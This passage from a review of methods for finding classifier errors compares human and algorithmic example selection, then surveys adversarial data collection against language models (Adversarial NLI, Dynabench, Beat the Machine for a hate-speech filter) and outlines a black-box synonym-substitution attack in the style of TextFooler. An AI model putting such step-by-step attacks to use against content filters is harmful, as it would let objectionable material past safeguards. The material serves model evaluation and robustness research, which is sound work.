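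With two digits to tell apart, the classifiers reached 96% accuracy after 20 labels when people chose the images and 85% when active learning did. With all ten digits, they reached 42% and 35%. With five digits, people did at least as well as active learning early on, but by the end only the best of the four maps matched it.

This lead looks less impressive because active learning did no better than random choice at the start, and with ten digits it needed about 50 labels to overtake it. The comparison with people stopped after 50 labels, so it covers the period when active learning is weakest. A procedure that tried every possible next image and kept the one that raised accuracy most did much better than either people or active learning, reaching 70% accuracy after 20 labels on the ten digits.

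The early lead probably comes from coverage. Twenty random images leave an average of 1.2 of the ten digits without an example, and a classifier can't recognise a digit it has no example of. Somebody who looks at the map can click once in each cluster. This also explains why people gained most with two digits, which form clearly separate clusters, and less with ten, which overlap.

Active learning did better when Bernard and colleagues limited the time instead of the number of labels. Participants now had five minutes and supplied the labels themselves. In one condition they labelled images that an algorithm suggested. In another they picked images from the map, where they could also draw a loop around many images and label them together. They labelled about 450 images on average this way, far more than in any other condition, but the classifiers trained on the algorithm's suggestions were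 still more accurate. Many participants had not labelled every digit, because sorting through a large group of similar images took time and nobody had told them to cover all ten.

Bernard and colleagues identified ten strategies that their participants used. Some people began with dense clusters or the centres of clusters, some spread their clicks evenly across the map, and some looked for outliers or for perfectly formed digits. When the map showed the classifiers' predictions, people paid more attention to the borders and overlaps between classes, which is similar to uncertainty sampling.

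If people do well because of a strategy that somebody can write down, a program can use the same strategy. Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, turned all ten into algorithms and ran them on four datasets. To spread labels evenly, for example, the program picks the unlabelled case $x$ that lies farthest from its nearest labelled case $t$:

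$$\arg\max_{x} \; \min_{t} \; d(x, t),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cases. To imitate people who start with dense areas, it gives half the weight to this distance and half to how crowded the neighbourhood of $x$ is. Strategies that use only the layout of the data worked well early on, and strategies that use the classifier's predictions worked better later. Only one of the ten, picking ideal-looking examples, still needed somebody to supply a typical example of each class.

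This weakens the case for human choice in the first study. All 16 of its active-learning strategies relied on classifiers' predictions, which are of little use before the classifiers have learned anything, so the algorithms had no good way to choose their first examples. The people might lose some of their advantage against a program that spreads its first picks evenly and then turns to uncertain cases.

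*Interactive visual labelling versus active learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) used a similarly weak baseline. Nine people who knew machine learning chose examples from two datasets, one of 200 images of four digits and the other of 192 countries in four income groups. From each dataset, they chose 30 examples with each of three displays in a tool called mVis: a similarity map like the one above, a grid of scatterplots, and parallel coordinates, which draw each case as a line across a row of axes. All three displays led to more accurate classifiers than active learning did, and the similarity map led to the most accurate ones. But the active-learning score was the average of three forms of uncertainty sampling, which often did worse than random choice. On the digits, active learning was also catching up as the labels accumulated.

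The display influenced which examples people picked. With parallel coordinates, they chose the peaks and valleys of the lines, so they started with extreme countries and neglected middle-income ones. People's choices can therefore leave their own gaps in the training data, depending on what stands out on the screen.

In *cVIL*, Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner (2024) tried to make visual labelling work for larger collections, where a map becomes too crowded. Their tool groups images by the class that the classifier currently assigns to them and orders each group by a measure such as uncertainty. One such measure subtracts the gap between the two highest class probabilities from 1, so an image whose two highest probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 scores 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8. People can label the doubtful images one at a time, or check a range of easy ones and confirm them all at once.

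Matt and colleagues compared cVIL with active learning only in simulation. Labelling doubtful images one at a time did no better than active learning. Confirming batches of easy images was clearly better on the most complex of four image collections, slightly better on a second and about equal on the other two. The simulated user made no mistakes, though, because each batch ended just before the first image that the classifier had misclassified.

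Sixteen real people then labelled 2,000 photographs with each of two interfaces, cVIL and a scatterplot. The median accuracy was 98.4% with cVIL and 96.05% with the scatterplot. These figures exclude one participant who accidentally confirmed a batch under the wrong class, which drastically lowered the accuracy. Among the other 15, accuracy did not depend significantly on the number of images they had labelled in batches. So the benefit that batches had in simulation did not clearly appear with real users, but the excluded participant's mistake showed the risk of labelling in batches.

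### People as learners and as teachers

In the experiments with displays, it is hard to tell whether people chose badly or saw the data badly. *Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, used a simpler task that separates the two somewhat better. It gave 33 students the threshold problem, with the students themselves as the learners. They saw pictures of "alien eggs" ranging from spiky to smooth and had to find the shape at which the eggs switched from mostly hatching snakes to mostly hatching birds. With probability $\varepsilon$, an egg hatched the wrong animal. Thirteen students watched random eggs hatch, while 14 chose each egg themselves. Each session had 45 eggs, and the students guessed the boundary after every third egg.

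The students who chose their own eggs found the boundary faster as long as there was little noise. Their error shrank exponentially, as the theory of active learning predicts, but at a much lower rate. For a version of binary search that tolerates noise, the expected error after $n$ eggs is at most

$$2\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}\right)^{n}.$$

Castro and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the students' errors. Their fitted rates translate into the following numbers of eggs needed to halve the error:

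| Share of wrong outcomes | Students who chose their eggs | Algorithm (guaranteed rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | about 140 | about 140 |

The last row doesn't show that the students chose well. With that much noise, even the algorithm's guarantee is very weak, and the students who chose eggs did no better than those who watched random ones. In the other rows, part of the gap probably comes from eyesight. Most people can't tell two eggs apart if they differ by less than about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, so at some point no choice of egg could have helped the students much.

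Six more students watched eggs that the algorithm had chosen. They did better than the students who chose their own eggs when noise was high, but nearly all had noticed that the algorithm was closing in on the boundary and copied its latest egg. Castro and colleagues regard this result as inconclusive.

A teacher has an advantage over these students because she already knows the answer. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether ordinary people use this advantage. In their first experiment, 160 crowd workers taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values. A face was angry, for instance, if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth turned down, regardless of its other features.

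Four examples are enough to teach this rule. The teacher shows an angry face and then another with every irrelevant feature reversed, which proves that none of those features matters. She then shows two faces that are not angry, each differing from an angry face in one relevant feature. In general, a rule with $r$ relevant features out of $n$ takes $r + 2$ examples, or $n + 1$ if every feature is relevant.

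Only one of the 80 people who taught without instructions found this method, and only 17 ever gave the program enough information to identify the rule. Of the other 80, who received step-by-step instructions for the method, 41 conveyed the rule, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After as many examples as a perfect teacher would need, the program classified 82% of faces correctly with instructed teachers and 39% with the others. Both figures would be higher if the program had guessed, but it answered "not sure" unless all the remaining rules gave the same answer.

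Most people don't seem to think of the most informative examples unprompted. Cakmak and Thomaz describe an earlier experiment in which people taught a threshold on a line. Most started from the two ends and alternated between them, and nobody used the two examples next to the threshold, which would have been enough to teach it. Starting with clear cases makes sense with a human pupil, who may be confused if many things change at once, but the programs being taught didn't have this problem.

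Cakmak and Thomaz also gave people looser advice, to vary their positive examples and choose negative ones that were almost positive. This helped with the faces, though less than the step-by-step method. In another experiment, 40 people picked photographs to teach a program to tell polar bears from other animals by their colours. The advice led to higher accuracy after five photographs, but a program that applied it mechanically did better overall than the people.

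Some of the people who received the advice chose a photograph of a panda, which to a person is an obvious near miss for a polar bear. But the program compared only colours, and by that measure the photograph was not close to the boundary. So people can misjudge what is hard for a model even after being told which features it uses.

These experiments compared human teachers with an ideal teacher, or with a program that had access to all the answers, and found that instructions close much of the gap. None compared human teachers with active learning. An instructed person might well do better than active learning on such tasks, but these results don't establish it.

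### Letting people start and the algorithm continue

The people who taught faces with step-by-step instructions usually got the positive examples right. They had trouble with the negative ones, where they had to remember which features they had already switched. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore suggest that the person supply the two positive faces and the program choose the rest for the person to label.

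In principle, examples from a person can greatly reduce the number a program needs. For a rule with eight relevant features out of 16, a program that tries faces at random needs about 256 on average to find its first positive one. If a person provides that face, the program can reverse each of the 16 features in turn to see whether the label changes, which takes 17 examples in total. If the person also provides the second face, the program only has to test the eight features that the two faces share. The total then falls to ten, which is the minimum even for a perfect teacher. Most of the reduction comes from the first face, much as a single hateful page gives the interval learner its starting point.

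Attenberg and Provost tested such a mixture, again with a simulated searcher. Their program began with guided learning and switched to uncertainty sampling when the accuracy gained per unit of cost fell below a set threshold. On the discussion-group messages, with a search costing as much as eight labels, the mixture reached an AUC in the high 0.90s at far lower cost than either method alone. The two methods were equally good on their own at that price, but combining them helped because searching found the missing groups and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary. Attenberg and Provost report that a mixture also worked best in the company's own operations.

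Knowing when to switch is difficult. When Lin and colleagues tried this mixture on the headlines, it was not clearly better than guided learning alone. The estimates of future gains were sometimes wildly wrong, so the program switched far too early or far too late, and it could not switch back.

Their own algorithm, MB-CB (for "Make Balanced, Cost Bound"), keeps both options open. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to learn which one pays best while playing them. Here the "machines" are searching and labelling uncertain cases. For each method $v$, the algorithm computes

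$$c_v - \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_v}},$$

where $c_v$ is its current estimate of what one positive costs by that method, $n_v$ is how often it has used the method, and $N$ is the number of uses of all methods together. It picks the method with the lower value, buys 50 examples and updates the estimate. The second term makes a method look cheaper the less the algorithm has used it, so an early run of bad luck doesn't rule the method out for good. The algorithm also keeps the training set at no more than about three negatives per positive. After a search it adds random cases as negatives, and after labelling it discards any surplus.

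When only one headline in 1,000 was about health, MB-CB began with labelling because it cost less, found almost no positives and switched to searching for them. Once the classifier had learned from the headlines found by searching, labelling began to yield positives and the algorithm switched back to it. Lin and colleagues expected even better results from having people label the headlines that the classifier already predicted were positive. In the early stages, this found fewer positives than uncertainty sampling did, presumably because a barely trained classifier's positive predictions are unreliable.

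Lin and colleagues compared methods by plotting F1 score against money spent and measuring the area under the curve. The F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most positives and raises few false alarms. By this measure, MB-CB beat Attenberg and Provost's mixture by 14.3 points. Lin and colleagues call this the largest gain in the abstract, but the average over all topics and ratios in the results section and conclusion. In either case, the gain comes from better timing, since both methods could use the same searches and uncertainty sampling.

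MB-CB counts positive examples regardless of what the model learns from them. A tenth page from the same hateful forum counts as much as the first page of a kind that the filter has never caught. Attenberg and Provost wanted tools that steer searchers away from pages the model already recognises and toward unexplored parts of the class. Such tools would give people a reason to look for the model's errors and not just for more examples of the class.

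The case for having people search for training examples is strongest when a class is rare and the classifier hasn't yet seen some of its varieties. Searching also has to be cheap. At Lin and colleagues' prices, it is no longer the cheaper way to get positive examples once more than a fifth of the cases people label are positive. If the classes are about equally common and people can see the pool, their choices help with the first few dozen labels, though a program that spreads its picks evenly might do the same. Active learning works better once the classifier has examples of every important kind and mainly needs to refine its boundaries, or when people have only a few minutes to work.

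## How are people set to work finding a model's errors?

The people in these experiments searched for members of a rare class, whether or not the classifier already recognised them. To find a model's errors instead, searchers have to know when they have found one, and the pay has to steer them towards the errors that matter. Attenberg and colleagues went through four versions of their game before they were satisfied with these details.

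### Four versions of Beat the Machine

In the first version, crowd workers submitted web addresses that they expected the hate-speech filter to misjudge. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter got wrong. Attenberg and colleagues had other, trusted people label the pages to identify these errors, which took from a few minutes to a few hours. Until then, the workers didn't know how well they were doing, so they couldn't learn much from one attempt to the next.

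The second version ran the filter on each page immediately and showed the player its answer. A player who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once the judges confirmed the error. This solved the delay, but players now mostly sent in the wrong kind of error, benign pages that the filter blocked. These are much easier to find than hateful pages that it lets through, and both paid the same. Other players cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the filter was wrong.

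Attenberg and colleagues then split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for hateful pages that the filter would let through, and in the other, only for benign pages that it would block. In the first task, the researchers could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly labelled as hateful, which made cheating harder.

Finally, they tied the bonus to the filter's confidence. A hateful page earned the full 50 cents if the filter was almost certain it was benign, and proportionally less if the filter called it benign with 75% confidence. Pages that the filter got right but was unsure about earned a small bonus. Players therefore had the strongest reason to look for unknown unknowns.

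For comparison, Attenberg and colleagues used stratified sampling, which they call the standard check. They divided the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins, randomly drew the same number of pages from each and had students label them. This usually finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more pages with middle scores.

| | Errors among stratified pages | Errors among players' pages |
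|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors that players found were objectionable pages that the filter had classified as benign with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified samples were close to the decision boundary.

The percentages in the table are not quite comparable. Players saw the filter's answer before they submitted a page and could drop the pages it got right, so they may have tried many more pages than they submitted. Attenberg and colleagues also point out that stratified sampling would find more errors if it took more pages from the middle bins, although the extra errors would be known unknowns. The kind of error the game found is a better argument for it than the percentages. If a quarter of the hate-speech errors were confident misses, then about one submission in 15 exposed one, for 50 cents plus the judges'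 time.

Such errors are more useful to a developer if they form groups than if each one is a fluke. To test whether the players' errors formed groups, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them to distinguish objectionable pages that the filter had let through from benign pages that it had blocked. The classifier did well on the remaining errors, which it could not have done if the pages had nothing in common. It also did better than a classifier trained and tested in the same way on the pages from stratified sampling. Each classifier did poorly on the other's pages, so the two methods had found different kinds of error.

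This suggests that the filter systematically got whole areas wrong. But part of the similarity may come from the way people search. A player who finds one forum full of missed pages and submits 20 of them has found a single gap, and those 20 pages will be easy to classify together. The experiment also didn't test whether retraining the filter on the errors would improve it.

### Writing against a model in rounds

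Asking people to write or find cases that a particular model gets wrong is known as adversarial data collection, and that model is the target model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, turned this into a cycle in which the cases from each round help to train the next target model. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each round had five steps:

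1. A crowd worker, the writer, receives a short passage and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither.
2. The writer composes a statement that fits this label but might lead the model to choose another one.
3. The model returns a probability for each label. If it chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
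4. If the model gets it wrong, the writer explains why, and two other people check the label. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third person decides. Two checkers who agree with each other can overrule the writer, and the researchers discard cases on which nobody agrees.
5. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors for testing, train a new model on the remaining examples together with older data, and start again with new passages.

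In one passage, for example, a biker collided with a lamppost. The writer needed a statement that was definitely correct and wrote that the lamppost was stationary. The model answered "neither", presumably because the passage doesn't include that detail. Both checkers agreed with the writer, since lampposts don't normally move.

The fooling rate is the share of submitted cases on which the target model errs and other people confirm the correct answer.

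| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Examples | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent errors, before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Fooling rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 3 min 19 s | 5 min 55 s | 4 min 44 s |

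The fooling rate fell by more than half after the first round, both because of the new training data and because Nie and colleagues replaced the first target model, BERT, with a group of stronger language models called RoBERTa. Between rounds 2 and 3, which both used RoBERTa models, the rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

In rounds 2 and 3, checkers rejected about half of the apparent errors. Without this checking, the models would have seemed to fail about twice as often.

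Nie and colleagues also trained on the statements that the model had labelled correctly, without checking them, so most of the training examples were not counterexamples. Judging by the fooling rates, the three rounds produced about 16,000 confirmed errors, of which 6,400 went into the tuning and test sets. This leaves about 10,000 confirmed errors among the 163,000 training examples, or 6%.

Training on this data still helped with the new tests. A RoBERTa model trained on three older datasets scored 54.0%, 24.2% and 22.4% on the tests from the three rounds, where guessing would score 33%. With the new data added, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. To check whether the gains came only from having more data, Nie and colleagues also replaced some of the older examples with new ones, keeping the total the same. The gains were similar.

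They concluded that models learn more from adversarial examples than from the same number of ordinary ones. This was true on tests made of adversarial examples, but on two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI, accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points when they replaced part of the full training set with adversarial examples.

On tests built by other researchers, the model's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning but stayed near 62% for negation. Writers had used numbers, dates and ages in about a third of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed from the first two rounds, so the model may have improved mainly on the weaknesses that writers often targeted.

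### Dynabench

Nie and colleagues built their cycle for a single task. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) announced a public website that offered the same kind of cycle for many tasks, starting with four: NLI, answering questions about a passage, recognising whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment), and detecting hate speech.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where people tried to fool models. Visitors typed an example into their browser and saw the target model's answer almost immediately. They could see which words had influenced the answer most and explain why they thought the model had failed. Crowd workers and volunteers used the same system, and a leaderboard ranked the people who had fooled models. Once better models could handle most of the collected errors, the researchers in charge of a task could start a new round in which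 people tried to fool those models.

Researchers have also adapted the procedure to different tasks. In the sentiment task, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, and others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. Editing led to more varied language. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also made a minimal change that turned a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse.

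Dynabench's fooling rate, which Kiela and colleagues call the validated model error rate, is

$$\frac{\text{model errors confirmed by other people}}{\text{all examples}}.$$

The error rate was 33.2% for natural language inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues took these rates as a sign that language processing was far from solved, but warned that they might not be comparable because the interfaces and target models differed.

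The NLI figure of 33.2% also doesn't match what the formula gives for all 170,294 examples listed for the task. These apparently include the 169,265 from *Adversarial NLI*, where the fooling rate was only 9.5%. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 others had been confirmed errors, the overall rate would have been about 10%. Perhaps 33.2% is the rate for the newest round alone. Comparing fooling rates therefore requires checking which examples they cover.

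Adversarial examples are also expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking one example at about $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and expected it to rise as models became harder to fool. They hoped the resulting tests would last longer and so be worth the money. Meta AI went further and claimed that the process "cannot saturate", meaning models could never exhaust it as they exhaust a fixed test. Researchers can always start another round, but it will produce a useful test only if people can still find errors at a price somebody is willing to pay.

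Dynabench also hosted a contest for the first workshop on adversarial data collection, held in July 2022. Each team wrote 100 questions about short passages, and the answer to each had to be a continuous piece of the passage. The target model stayed the same throughout, and teams competed for the highest validated error rate.

*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the approach of a team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, which came first, pending the final check, with a model error rate of 62%. The team listed constructions and kinds of reasoning that might cause errors, tried them out in a pilot, and used the most successful ones in the contest. One passage said that the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team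 asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", apparently because the day and month matched.

Even for this team, only a few strategies fooled the model more than half the time. Its members also skipped passages that looked unpromising and wrote several questions about promising ones. Their 62% is therefore the error rate on questions that experts wrote about passages they chose, and is weak evidence of how often the model would fail on ordinary questions.

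Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, recorded the time they spent on the same contest. A person working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model. Two people working together needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and three needed 74. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups did better, which could also be true, because a group may succeed more often and still take more working time per success. People working alone fooled the model with 21 of their 49 questions, pairs with 19 of 37, and groups of three with 5 of 14, but these numbers are too small to show whether larger groups succeed more often.

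### Trivia writers and photograph hunters

Professional and hobby trivia writers already know how to write hard but fair questions. In a 2019 project mentioned by Nie and colleagues, Wallace, Rodriguez and others had trivia experts write questions that computer systems would get wrong. Boyd-Graber, who took part in the project, describes this line of work in an abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). The writers work with a retrieval-based system, which looks up stored information related to their question. If they can see what it finds, they can tell which clue gives the answer away and replace it.

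This project gave writers incentives both to fool the model and to write interesting questions that people could answer. Boyd-Graber reports that computers beat the best human players on normal questions but struggle with these. He argues that showing writers retrieved information gives them more varied material, makes the work less frustrating and draws on their expertise.

In CATS4ML, the contest that Aroyo and Paritosh described, participants had to pick photographs from Open Images rather than write examples. The contest was limited to 23 labels, such as "bird", "lipstick", "nurse" and "funeral", and participants looked for photographs on which they thought a model would get one of these labels wrong. It ran from January to April 2021, and Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) report the results in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*.

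Only ten people took part, but they submitted over 14,000 pairs of a photograph and a label, of which 10,668 were valid and unique. Nineteen raters judged whether each label applied to its photograph. The organisers then collected 14 more ratings for each of the 8,326 pairs on which the raters seriously disagreed or at least one of six models contradicted the majority. On the remaining 22%, the raters largely agreed and all six models matched the majority, so the participants had apparently guessed wrong.

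For 4,300 pairs, a large majority of raters said that the label applied, and for 2,264, a large majority said that it did not. The other 4,104 pairs, or 38%, were ambiguous. The ambiguous share was 8% for "chopsticks", 52% for "bird" and 87% for "coach". Parrish and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the way images depict things, differences in raters' backgrounds and unclear task definitions.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, another account of the contest, argues that existing tests contain too few naturally ambiguous photographs. Such photographs can show whether a model is suitably unsure, but they can't serve as counterexamples because they have no agreed correct answer.

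### Where fooling a model goes wrong

People paid for finding a model's errors have a reason to submit ambiguous cases, and human checkers don't catch all of them. In *Adversarial NLI*, one expert analysed 500 examples from each round and flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable, although people had already checked them. A later analysis, which Li and Michael cite in the 2022 workshop volume, put the share at about 5%, but it also relied on one expert's judgment.

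In one passage in *Adversarial NLI*, a man named Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The writer's statement was that he gave some of it, and the writer and both checkers called this definitely incorrect. The model answered "definitely correct", which was counted as an error. In formal logic the model's answer is right, because someone who gave all of the information also gave some of it.

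Even a clear label can go out of date. Another writer stated that the film *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old, because the original came out in 1978 and a remake in 2004. The checkers agreed, and the statement was correct in 2019. A model that works out the films' ages today should reject the statement, but the test would count this as an error.

Writers also tend to repeat whatever worked last time. Nie and colleagues tried to limit this in rounds 2 and 3 by picking the target model at random from a group for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. They also reserved some writers' examples for the tests, to check whether models were learning individual habits. A RoBERTa model that had not trained on the new data scored 31.1% on the full test and 31.4% on the reserved writers' part. After training on that data, it scored 53.7% and 49.7%. Nie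 and colleagues call the difference between the full test and the reserved part negligible, but it appeared only after training, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning how particular people write.

Nie and colleagues also trained a model that saw the statements but not the passages, so it could not do the actual task. It scored 46.3% on the round 2 test, only slightly below the 48.9% scored by a model that saw both. Guessing would score 33%, so the wording of the statements must give away some of the labels. Nie and colleagues take the result as evidence that the test is hard, but they acknowledge that wording could give away labels if, for example, writers use more negations when they contradict a passage.

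In question answering, software first has to decide whether the model's answer matches the person's. Dynabench did this by counting words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in model's answer} + \text{words in person's answer}}.$$

Dynabench accepted the model's answer if this word-overlap score was above 0.4. The rule makes sense for "New York" and "New York City", which score 0.8. But Romero Diaz and colleagues asked what a film producer was working on, and the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. The two answers share four words, so the score was 8/11, or about 0.73, and Dynabench accepted the wrong answer.

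This happened often enough to affect the team's result. Dynabench credited the team with 47 errors in 100 questions. The team added ten that the software had missed, mostly because of this rule, and removed two because its own members had selected the wrong answer by mistake, which brought the total to 55.

The rule could also count a correct answer as an error. In the question about the Opry, the team's answer was "then-suburban Hillsboro Theatre (now the Belcourt)". If the model had answered "Belcourt", it would have been right but scored only about 0.29. Human checkers could catch this mistake because they review apparent errors, but they would not normally see a wrong answer that the software had accepted.

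During their pilot, Kovatchev and colleagues typed in a question that wasn't a meaningful English sentence and selected a date as the answer. Dynabench reported that they had fooled the model. Only a human check would keep such a question out of the data.

Many valid questions were also unlike anything a normal user would ask. One of Romero Diaz and colleagues' own began, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They suggest that annotation websites should score questions for naturalness as well. Kovatchev and colleagues are less worried, arguing that people can understand unusual sentences and a good model should too. They add that somebody might well ask a digital assistant where a show was playing on a certain date. This is convincing for the Opry question, but less so for the one about Buffy.

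## How do programs search for counterexamples, and how can people help them?

A writer for *Adversarial NLI* needed three to six minutes for each confirmed error. In that time, a program can run the target model on thousands of cases, but it can't identify the wrong answers without a source of correct ones. Automatic methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Ranking cases by difficulty

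The simplest method is to use uncertainty sampling for testing. A program sorts a pool of unlabelled cases by a score meant to be high where the model is likely to be wrong, and people label the cases at the top.

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, compared several scores for finding hard cases. They used two collections of small pictures and models that were right about 92–93% of the time. The simplest score is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts, where a low value marks a hard case. Another comes from running the same picture 50 times, each time with a random part of the model's neurons switched off. If the results vary a lot, the model is uncertain. A third, from earlier work, measures "surprise", which is how much the neurons' activity differs from their activity on the training pictures.

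The scores based on uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's errors, while the surprise scores stayed below 0.1. The plain probability did about as well as the scores that needed 50 runs. Sorting cases by a score with a correlation of 0.4 puts many more errors near the top than a random order would, but people will still label many cases that the model got right. As in training, the method misses errors that the model makes with confidence.

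### Changing a case until the answer flips

A program can also start with a case the model gets right and alter it slightly until the model's answer changes. Because the alteration is small, the program treats the correct answer as unchanged and counts the model's new answer as an error, so nobody has to label the altered case.

For pictures, Ma and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, among others. It works out from the model's internal numbers in which direction to shift each pixel, and it repeats tiny shifts until the model gives a different answer. Words don't allow tiny shifts, so programs replace them with others of similar meaning. The best-known example is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It treats the target model as a black box, which means that it uses only the model's output. A search of this kind works roughly as follows:

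1. Take a text that the model labels correctly. Leave out one word at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the right label falls.
2. Start with the word that mattered most, and look up words with a similar meaning that fit the sentence.
3. Try each of them. If one flips the answer, stop.
4. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowered the confidence most, and go on to the next word.

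*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labelled "I'm honestly so dejected, you know" as positive with 94% confidence after "dejected" replaced "sad" in the original sentence.

The program must query the model each time it tries a change. For a review of 100 words with 20 candidates per word, the first step takes 100 queries, and each replacement takes up to 20 more. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) describes a later method that changed the model's answer more than 90% of the time and made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. It was still slow because each trial needed a query, and some of its replacements were not synonyms.

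A wrong synonym can change the correct answer, and the model may then be right to change its answer too. Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 altered texts and found none whose correct label had changed, though a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to 3%. They also mention a small spelling change that turned "June 15", a date, into "John 15", a Bible verse.

The search also never moves far from its starting pages. If none of them expresses hatred of dwarves, replacing words with synonyms won't produce one that does.

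### Filtering out the easy cases

Adversarial filtering starts with a labelled dataset, removes the cases that a model gets right and keeps the rest. Its purpose is to get rid of cases whose wording gives away the label, like the statements in *Adversarial NLI* that a model could often label without reading the passage. The first version had to generate surplus cases and retrain a large model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper one called AFLite, for "lightweight adversarial filtering":

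1. Set aside a small part of the dataset and train a language model on it. For WinoGrande this was 6,000 of 53,000 cases, which the researchers then threw away.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining case into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This happens only once.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of a random subset, and let it predict the labels of all the other cases. Repeat this with new subsets.
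4. Give each case $e$ the score
$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } e}{\text{number of predictions for } e}.$$
5. Remove the cases with high scores.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to datasets about the order of events. It used 20 classifiers and removed every case that scored above 0.8, where the score is the share of predictions for that case that are right. If 12 of the 20 classifiers predict a case and 11 are right, the case scores 0.92 and is removed, but if only seven are right, it scores 0.58 and is kept.

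AFLite has an advantage over most earlier methods because nobody has to know beforehand what gives the labels away. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite removed cases with giveaways that researchers had not identified, whereas the older methods for natural language inference each targeted a known giveaway.

But AFLite can only remove cases, so it can't fill a gap in the dataset. Its score also can't distinguish a case with a giveaway from one that is easy because it is clear. Wrong labels tend to survive the filter, because a classifier's right answer to a mislabelled case is counted as wrong. Suppose 33 of 1,000 cases have wrong labels and the filter removes 600 cases, all of them correctly labelled. The share of wrong labels then rises from 3.3% to more than 8%, which can make the filtered test less fair.

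### Sending people to suspicious groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who gave the example of the white dogs, designed an algorithm to find confident errors. It needs a pool of unlabelled cases, the target model's answers and confidence scores, and a person who can label a limited number of cases. The user first picks the class that would do the most harm if assigned wrongly. For the hate-speech filter this would be "benign", because a hateful page given that label gets through. The algorithm then considers only the cases that the model put in this class with a confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments).

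It first divides these cases into groups. It collects short descriptions that many cases share, such as "contains this word but not that one", and adds them one at a time until every case belongs to a group. It gives priority to descriptions that cover many ungrouped cases, and to groups whose members have similar features and similar model confidence. These groups should bring together errors with the same cause.

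The second step is a bandit algorithm like the one in MB-CB, with groups as the slot machines. The algorithm draws one case from each group for the person to label. After that, it always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}(i) + b(i),$$

where $\bar{u}(i)$ is the group's average payoff so far and $b(i)$ is a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. An error pays 1, minus a fraction of what the label cost. A correct answer pays nothing and still incurs the cost.

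An ordinary bandit algorithm is designed for options whose average reward stays the same, but a group can run out of errors as people check its members. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight, in proportion to how much the group has shrunk since. After ten draws from a group of 20, the first result counts about half as much as the latest.

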